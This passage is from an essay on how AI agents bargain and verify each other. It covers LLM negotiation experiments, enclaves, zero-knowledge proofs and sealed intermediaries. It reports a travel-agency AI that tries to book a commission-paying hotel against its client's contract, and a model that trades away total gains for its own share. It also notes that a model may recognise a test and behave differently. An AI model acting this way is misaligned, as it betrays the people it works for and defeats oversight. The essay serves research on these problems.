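| A buyer and a seller bargain over one item | own value or cost, and the range of the other's | that a profitable price exists | the other's value or cost |
| Three buyers and three sellers bid in an auction | own value or cost | the ranking of buyers by value and sellers by cost | everyone's values and costs |

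When agents bargaining over one item could exchange up to four messages, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 reached agreement 70 percent of the time with coarse information and 93.3 percent with exact information. Erdogan and colleagues scored the agreements from 0, when one side gets everything, to 1, for an even split. GPT-5.1's average score fell from 0.84 with coarse information to 0.24 with exact information, which corresponds to a split of about 94 to 6. With six messages, the agreement rate for xAI's Grok 4.7 rose from 80 to 100 percent, while its score fell from 0.89 to 0.17.

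With a limit of two messages, the opener names a price and the other side can only accept or refuse, as in the running example. When GPT-5.1 opened as the seller, its share of the gains rose from 68.8 percent with coarse information to 97.3 percent with exact information. When the buyer opened, the seller's share fell from 27.4 to 0.4 percent. The results with exact information are close to what theory predicts for an agent that knows the other side's reservation value and makes the only offer.

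Exact information was much less useful to the side that could only respond. When the buyer opened a two-message negotiation and only the seller had exact information, nine of the ten models did no better as sellers than they had with coarse information, and some did worse. Longer negotiations usually reduced the opener's advantage. With six messages and exact information, GPT-5.1 sellers got 74.5 percent when they opened and 32.6 percent when they did not. Grok 4.7 sellers were an exception, still getting 98.7 percent when they opened.

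With six messages, seven of the ten models did better with exact information than with coarse information, on a measure that counts failed negotiations as 0. GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.7 did worse.

In the other two markets, Erdogan and colleagues measured the share of the possible gains that the agents achieved together.

| Market and model | Coarse information | Exact information |
|---|---|---|
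| Exchange, GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| Exchange, GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Exchange, GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |
| Exchange, Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| Auction, GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Auction, Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
| Auction, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Auction, Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Auction, Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

In the auctions, gains fell for all ten models except Gemini 3.7 Flash. Each agent named one price without seeing the others' prices, and a pair traded only if the buyer's bid was at least the seller's price. With exact information, every model asked for more above its costs when selling, and nine models bid further below their values when buying. The auction still matched buyers and sellers who could have achieved over 99 percent of the possible gains, but the buyer's bid was often below the seller's price. Both sides knew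 how much there was to gain and tried to take too much of it, like two agents that both demand 60.

Losses in the exchange market came from a different kind of self-serving behavior. GPT-6 Sol more often replaced a good proposal with one that increased its own gain but reduced the total. In markets where the agent that replied to the first message had more opportunity to do this, exact information increased that agent's gain by 11.1 percentage points of the possible total and reduced the other agent's by 22.5.

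Exact information helped some models with what was, for them, the harder problem of finding a good exchange. When Claude Sonnet 5 or Grok 4.3 received it, both sides gained. Exact values also became more useful as the number of goods grew, because a ranking is a poor guide to exchanges of many goods at once. With ten goods, nine of the ten models achieved more with exact than with coarse information, and GPT-6 Sol's result hardly changed. GPT-5.1's share of the possible gains rose from 63.8 to 80.4 percent. Exact information also prevented some mistakes. Across 90 negotiations at each level, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept a loss-making price eight times with minimal information, five times with coarse information, and never with exact information.

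In tests with four models and 30 exchange markets, Erdogan and colleagues also gave the values to a mediator, a third copy of the same model instructed to maximise the total gain. It proposed one exchange, which each side privately accepted or rejected. With exact information, the mediator came close to the maximum, whereas agents that negotiated directly did better with coarse information. With less information, direct negotiation beat the mediator, because the agents could learn from each other's messages and the mediator could not. The mediator's goal and procedure differed from the negotiators', so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from withholding the values from the negotiators.

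The experiment is weak evidence about whether an agent would choose to disclose coarse facts, because the experimenters decided what to reveal and guaranteed that it was true. The bargaining market left out pairs with no profitable price, so the coarse information there was always good news. The models also ran with low reasoning effort, and more deliberation might have led them to moderate their demands in the auctions.

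## How an inspection can be carried out and where it can fail

The experimenters in those studies vouched for every fact that an agent received. Without an experimenter, agents have to verify for themselves what the other side shows them. This problem cannot arise in a program game, because the text each player reads is by definition the program that acts. In practice, B would send A a file. If the file contains a rule to refuse anything under 40, A learns that B can write such a rule, but not that B will follow it.

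Clifton suggests that AGIs could let their counterparts inspect copies of them. If agent B offers agent A a copy, A has to tell whether it is genuine. A could ask to read the code and weights directly on the device B is communicating from, but even that program might be a modified version of a more capable system elsewhere, or one of many copies, some set to start later. A would have to keep track of every copy that could act. B also takes a risk by granting such access, especially if it has no other copy to fall back on. More capable agents may get better at both verifying and faking, and it is unclear which ability would improve faster.

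### Enclaves and attestation

Attestation is evidence, usually from hardware or cryptography, that a stated program is the one running. The hardware version relies on a secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment. This is a processor feature that isolates a program, so that even the machine's operating system cannot read or alter it. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) sets out the procedure, which A and B could use as follows:

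1. B publishes its bargaining program and starts it in an enclave. The enclave records a measurement of the program, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the code.
2. The program takes in A's offer, along with secret data such as B's type, and produces a response.
3. The enclave issues a document containing the measurement and a fingerprint of the offer and response. It signs the document with a key that traces back to the hardware's manufacturer or operator.
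4. A checks the signature, computes the measurement of the published program for itself, and compares the two.

If they match, A knows that this exact program produced this response to this offer. B's type can stay hidden.

Running a language model inside an enclave slows it only slightly. Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a 4 to 8 percent loss of throughput on Nvidia's H100 chips. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, compared performance with the protection on and off on a machine with eight newer chips. Well-configured models lost 1 to 3 percent, while standard software not adapted to enclaves lost 30 to 40 percent. Training on all eight chips lost 10 to 13 percent, because the chips have to encrypt everything they send each other. Asad and Grunseid, who work for the company Confidential.ai,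 measured only speed and assumed that the protection was secure.

An enclave replaces trust in B with trust in the manufacturer and in whoever houses the machine. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to one manufacturer's enclaves, the design does not protect against invasive physical attacks, and researchers have shown that such attacks work. Attackers have also broken enclaves with software alone, as Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) report in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*. Physical attacks are a particular worry in bargaining because B's developer, who has the most to gain from a false attestation, may own the machine that B runs on and so have the access needed to produce one.

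A could insist on a neutral data centre. Allen and colleagues describe recent work that ties an attestation to evidence that the machine is registered and in a secured building. They also point out that a manufacturer working with a spy agency could issue valid attestations for a fake enclave. Two rival states might therefore find no manufacturer they both trust.

A more basic limit is that a valid attestation does not show that the program's input was true. If B's developer enters 10 as the cost of fighting, a program that works correctly will still certify that B is tough. Allen and colleagues give the example of a weather report. A trusted computer can prove that the report came from a particular website, but not that it was raining. Some private facts avoid this problem because they are part of the program. If B's code states explicitly how much B dislikes a fight, the measurement covers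 that too. To prove facts outside the code, such as the strength of an army, B still needs inspectors, sensors or records that A trusts.

Attestation also covers only one program in one enclave, and B could run a different program elsewhere. A can partly solve this by dealing only with the attested program. For example, the enclave could hold the only key that can sign a settlement on B's behalf. But B's other programs could still start a fight without the key.

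### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else, and it requires no trusted chip. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain how a developer can prove that a particular model produced a particular output:

1. The developer publishes a commitment to the model's weights. This is a short fingerprint that hides the weights but prevents the developer from changing them later.
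2. It runs the model and expresses the whole computation as equations over a finite set of numbers.
3. It answers random challenges about those equations. If it altered any step of the computation, it would fail with overwhelming probability.
4. The verifier checks the answers, typically within seconds, without repeating the computation.

The check can be short because most of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication, and each entry in the result is a long sum. A method called sumcheck verifies a sum of 2ⁿ terms in *n* rounds, so a sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds. For operations that are awkward to write as equations, the developer proves that each input-output pair appears in a table fixed beforehand.

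The proof hides the weights from the verifier, but Wang (2026) notes in *NanoZK* that it does not hide the input from the developer, who has to run the model on it. If A tests how B's model would respond to an offer, B's developer sees the offer.

Most of the computation goes into producing the proof. *DiFR* (2025) cites a general-purpose system that took about 2,646 seconds per token (a word or part of a word) for a model with 7 billion parameters. A more specialised system needed 803 seconds for one pass through a model with 13 billion. For fine-tuning, in which a developer adjusts a finished model, Xia and colleagues estimate that proving a step takes about a thousand times as much work as the step itself. But they also list a commercial system, Attestable, that proves the output of the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 at 53 tokens a second on one H100 chip. These figures are only roughly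 comparable because the systems differ in their security levels and number formats, but the fastest is quick enough for a negotiation in text. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a framework that can handle DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. Its proofs stay the same size however large the model is.

Agents that can accept weaker guarantees can use faster methods. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) presents a method that commits to a 7-billion-parameter model's computation in 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zero-knowledge proof. The verifier then checks only a sample of the internal values, and the guarantee does not rest on cryptographic assumptions alone.

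To show that it is tough, B may need to prove only that a committed number is no more than 10. This takes very little computation and doesn't require proving anything about a neural network. As with enclaves, the hard part is showing that the number is B's real cost of fighting.

A zero-knowledge proof also covers only a computation that has already happened. B can prove that its committed model refused 25, but not that it will use the same model next time. A could demand a proof with every move, which would expose a switch, though perhaps only after B had attacked.

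### Secure multi-party computation

Secure multi-party computation lets A and B compute a result from both sides' secrets without either seeing the other's. In a simple version, a soft B splits its cost of 40 into two random-looking numbers, such as 357 and −317, and sends A one of them. A does the same with its own secret. Each side then runs an agreed calculation on the pieces it holds, exchanging messages where necessary, and they combine their outputs only at the end to reveal the result.

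A and B could use this calculation to learn whether a deal exists without revealing what either would accept. But a soft B will still lie and enter a low cost if that gets it a higher payoff. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem applies to a calculation on unverified private inputs as it does to any other mediator. To do better, the agents would have to combine the calculation with some proof that the inputs are true.

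Running a language model in this way is very slow. Allen and colleagues cite a leading system that takes about five minutes per token for a 7-billion-parameter model. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026), in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, reviewed 62 systems that use multi-party computation, encryption that allows calculations on encrypted data, or both. The largest model any of them had run under conventional protection had 13 billion parameters. For a 70-billion-parameter model, Das and colleagues project minutes to hours per token. These estimates are loose, because only one of the 1,891 possible pairs of systems had been tested under comparable conditions. Most of the evidence also comes from systems that assume both sides follow the procedure, even if they try to learn more than they should. That assumption is optimistic for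 agents that might be about to fight.

The choice between the methods depends largely on whom the agents are prepared to trust.

| Method | What A can verify | What stays hidden | What A has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave | which program ran, and on what input | any data the program keeps secret | the manufacturer and the host |
| Zero-knowledge proof | that a committed model produced an output | the model's weights | the mathematics |
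| Multi-party computation | usually nothing beyond the result | both sides' secrets | that the participants do not collude or, in most systems, cheat |

### Knowing which program runs and knowing what it will do

A can use an enclave to confirm exactly which program B runs without knowing what that program will do. If the program is a rule such as "accept 25 or more", A can learn both by reading it. With billions of weights, a matching fingerprint shows only that B is using the weights it committed to. If B keeps them secret, an auditor could examine them and sign a statement about the model with that fingerprint, and the attestation would link the statement to the running model. But the auditor would have to understand the model, and some hidden behaviour resists inspection. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently during it. B might then be able to deviate undetectably,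 which would make inspection useless in a program game.

A could instead check what the agent does. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) propose running the agent inside a sealed environment called the Airlock, which both parties verify by attestation before they sign a contract. To use a tool, the agent must supply a formal proof that the contract will hold whatever happens. The Airlock checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof fails. Because the agent does the hard work of finding the proof, the checker can be small and simple.

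In one example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent. The contract limits spending to €2,000, requires hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and allows the agent to send a passport only to the consulate. The agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The booking fails because the agent cannot prove that the hotel meets the required rating, so nobody has to detect the conflict of interest. The Airlock also holds the agency's €300 fee and releases it once the agent proves that the trip is booked and the visa has been granted.

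Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract holds even if the agent is malicious, provided the Airlock is secure and the tool descriptions are accurate. Such a system could enforce A's promise to pay a tough B 40 if it held the contested resource and could verify B's type. It could not enforce a promise not to attack unless it also controlled all of A's means of attack.

When full verification is too expensive, random checks may be enough. Suppose A pays 40 to any B that claims to be tough, but B must leave a deposit of 30 with a third party. If a check exposes a false claim, B loses the deposit and gets only the 25 it would have received without the claim. A false claim therefore gains B 15 if A does not check and costs it 30 if A does. A has to check only one claim in three to make lying unprofitable.

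*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) tested spot checks with two agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. One proposed trades and the other approved or rejected them. When the trader attached specific claims, such as that a trade was within the risk limit, the other agent approved many more of the acceptable borderline trades, and bad approvals stayed rare even with few checks. Part of this result came from the test's design, because the approving agent had to reject borderline trades that came without claims.

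### Letting only the agreed result out

An enclave can also limit what an inspection reveals. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe a sealed enclave in which copies of the agents inspect each other and report only what the bargain requires. Suppose A and B send copies to an enclave at a neutral data centre. A's copy reads everything about B, including its type and any weak points, but sends out only an offer. The enclave then deletes both copies.

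If the agents have agreed that a tough B gets 40 and any other B gets 25, A learns from the offer only whether B is tough. But if they have not agreed on a division, A's copy will offer a soft B 10, using B's secrets against it even though they never leave the box. To protect B's rent, the agents need to commit to a division as well as use a sealed box.

They also have to restrict the form of the output. If A's copy could name any amount, it could reveal the location of B's weak point by offering 25.01 for north and 25.02 for south. Allowing only offers of 40 and 25 would prevent this.

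Deleting the copies is useful in itself. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) studies agents that can commit to forgetting what they have learned. Its main example is a spy with a list of names to sell. The buyer will not pay before seeing the list, and has no reason to pay afterwards. If the buyer can commit to forgetting the names unless it pays, the spy can show the list first. An enclave could make an AI agent's commitment credible, because the enclave can delete the only copy of the agent that has seen the list. Schlegel and Sun suggest that forgetting could also help agents bargain, because an agent that forgets past offers cannot use them to build a reputation for stubbornness.

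*NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to inventors and investors. In the model, an investor can use anything an inventor reveals without paying for it, so the inventor reveals nothing. If an invention is worth $800,000 with the investor's help and $400,000 without it, the inventor works alone and gets $400,000, while the investor gets nothing.

With an enclave, each side sends an AI agent, and the investor gives its agent a budget. The inventor's agent reveals the invention, and the two agents negotiate a price. If both accept, the enclave releases the invention to the investor and the payment to the inventor. Otherwise it deletes everything. Stephenson and colleagues assume that the agents split the gain from cooperation equally, so the inventor gets $600,000 and the investor $200,000. Their main theorem is that the inventor reveals everything and both sides are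 better off, as long as the secret is not worth more than the enclave can protect.

That limit depends on the companies that run the enclaves. The agents can divide the secret among several providers, so that at least *k* of them would have to collude to steal it. If each provider's breach has a probability *p* of being detected, and detection costs each colluder a penalty *C*, the theorem covers secrets worth up to

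*C* × *k* × (1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ) / (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

With a 20 percent chance of detection and a penalty of $1 million, a single provider can protect a secret worth $250,000, while three can protect one worth about $2.9 million. If the secret is worth more, the inventor reveals only part of it. Knowledge of a military weakness could be worth more than any penalty a company could pay, so this kind of deterrence may fail for the most valuable secrets.

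The theorem assumes an equal split of the gain, so it does not address how agents would agree on a division. In the running example, an equal split would give A 54, less than the 66 it gets from opaque bargaining, so A would stay out of the enclave.

The investor can also use the budget to get a better price. If it gives its agent only $450,000, the inventor still does better by selling than by working alone, but gets $150,000 less than under the equal split. The investor would lose deals with inventors who have better alternatives, but it might still gain overall. Stephenson and colleagues suggest that the inventor could respond by revealing less, or that the agents could be required to show their budgets first.

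AI agents may also make mistakes when they negotiate. Stephenson and colleagues find that a budget protects the investor from large overpayments, while the inventor's agent can reject offers that are too low. Both sides can therefore gain from the arrangement even if their agents make moderate errors.

They prefer enclaves to zero-knowledge proofs because a buyer that sees only proofs has to know what to ask. In their example, a buyer who wants a forklift gets proof that the item can lift 10,000 pounds and uses little gasoline, but receives an elephant. Similarly, A might ask B to prove its cost of fighting but not think to ask whether B has allies.

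### Trusted intermediaries

The agents could also give their secrets to a neutral third party. Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, propose using a language model that keeps no memory of the exchange and has strict rules on what goes in and comes out. It could answer questions that are too vague for a formula, such as whether two companies' plans conflict. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) proposes running the model in an enclave so that all parties can verify which model they are using. The parties would still have to trust its judgement, and each would have reason to mislead it.

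*LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026) tested a confidential intermediary with 344 people, who negotiated in pairs over the sale of a web domain. In one group, the first agreement was final. In the other, GPT-4.1 interviewed the buyer and seller separately after they agreed, then proposed a revised deal that took effect only if both accepted it.

Both sides accepted in 65 of 75 pairs, or 87 percent. Participants in this group rated their satisfaction with the final agreement at 5.64 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.90 in the other group. The model left the price unchanged in 73 of the 75 pairs. All of its proposals included terms besides the price, most often when to pay and who would handle the transfer. Only 12 of the 75 original agreements had included any such terms.

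Yang and Nyarko argue that people can disclose more safely once they have fixed the price. A buyer who needs a domain for a product launch would hide the deadline while haggling, because the seller could use it to hold out for more. Once the price is fixed, the buyer can reveal the deadline, and the seller may turn out to want a quick sale too. They cite an earlier procurement experiment in which suppliers could tell a buyer which project location suited it best. Only 42 percent did so when asked before the auction, compared with 94 percent of winning suppliers afterwards.

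The experiment does not test whether an intermediary can resolve a conflict over price, because the intermediary stepped in only after a pair had reached a deal, and rejecting its proposal left that deal in place. A and a tough B would fight before such an intermediary had anything to improve. Even if they reached a deal, it would set only a price, because the running example has no other terms to trade. Yang and Nyarko also acknowledge that some of the extra satisfaction may have come from the attention of being interviewed, since the other group had nothing similar.

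### Whether agents would adopt these methods in time

An agent can use these methods only if they are ready before it has to bargain. Clifton worries most about an early period when several AGIs compete and an agent could fall behind if it stops to build a more transparent successor. Agents might also become able to start destructive conflicts well before they can design successors or understand an opponent's inner workings. They would then be little better than humans at resolving conflicts caused by private information.

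How much an agent would sacrifice depends on the method. An enclave that slows a model by 1 to 3 percent is a small handicap in a race, and several companies already offer language models that run in enclaves. A developer in a close race might be less willing to accept 10 to 13 percent slower training. Building an advanced agent whose decisions others can understand would probably require a much larger sacrifice, and nobody yet knows how to do it. Attestation now supplies part of the transparency that conditional disclosure requires, but early AGIs may be able to prove which program they run long before they can show what that program will do.

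Getting both sides to agree to an inspection may be harder than meeting its technical requirements. They have to agree on a manufacturer, a host and a published program, and a side that expects to lose from disclosure has reason to delay. Stephenson and colleagues also expect institutional inertia and distrust of opaque technology to slow adoption.

Clifton suggests that even very advanced civilisations might be unable to verify each other's willingness to fight if that willingness depended on too many factors to summarise. The only way to find out might be to run resource-intensive simulations of what the other side would do.

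Partial adoption could even make conflict worse. Clifton warns that agents may make more threats if their commitments become more credible while other problems remain. Enclaves could have this effect, because attesting a simple rule is much easier than verifying a cost of fighting. Years before A can check whether B is tough, B might be able to prove that it is bound to refuse anything below 69. B would then have reason to adopt that rule, even at the risk of a clash with A's own commitments.
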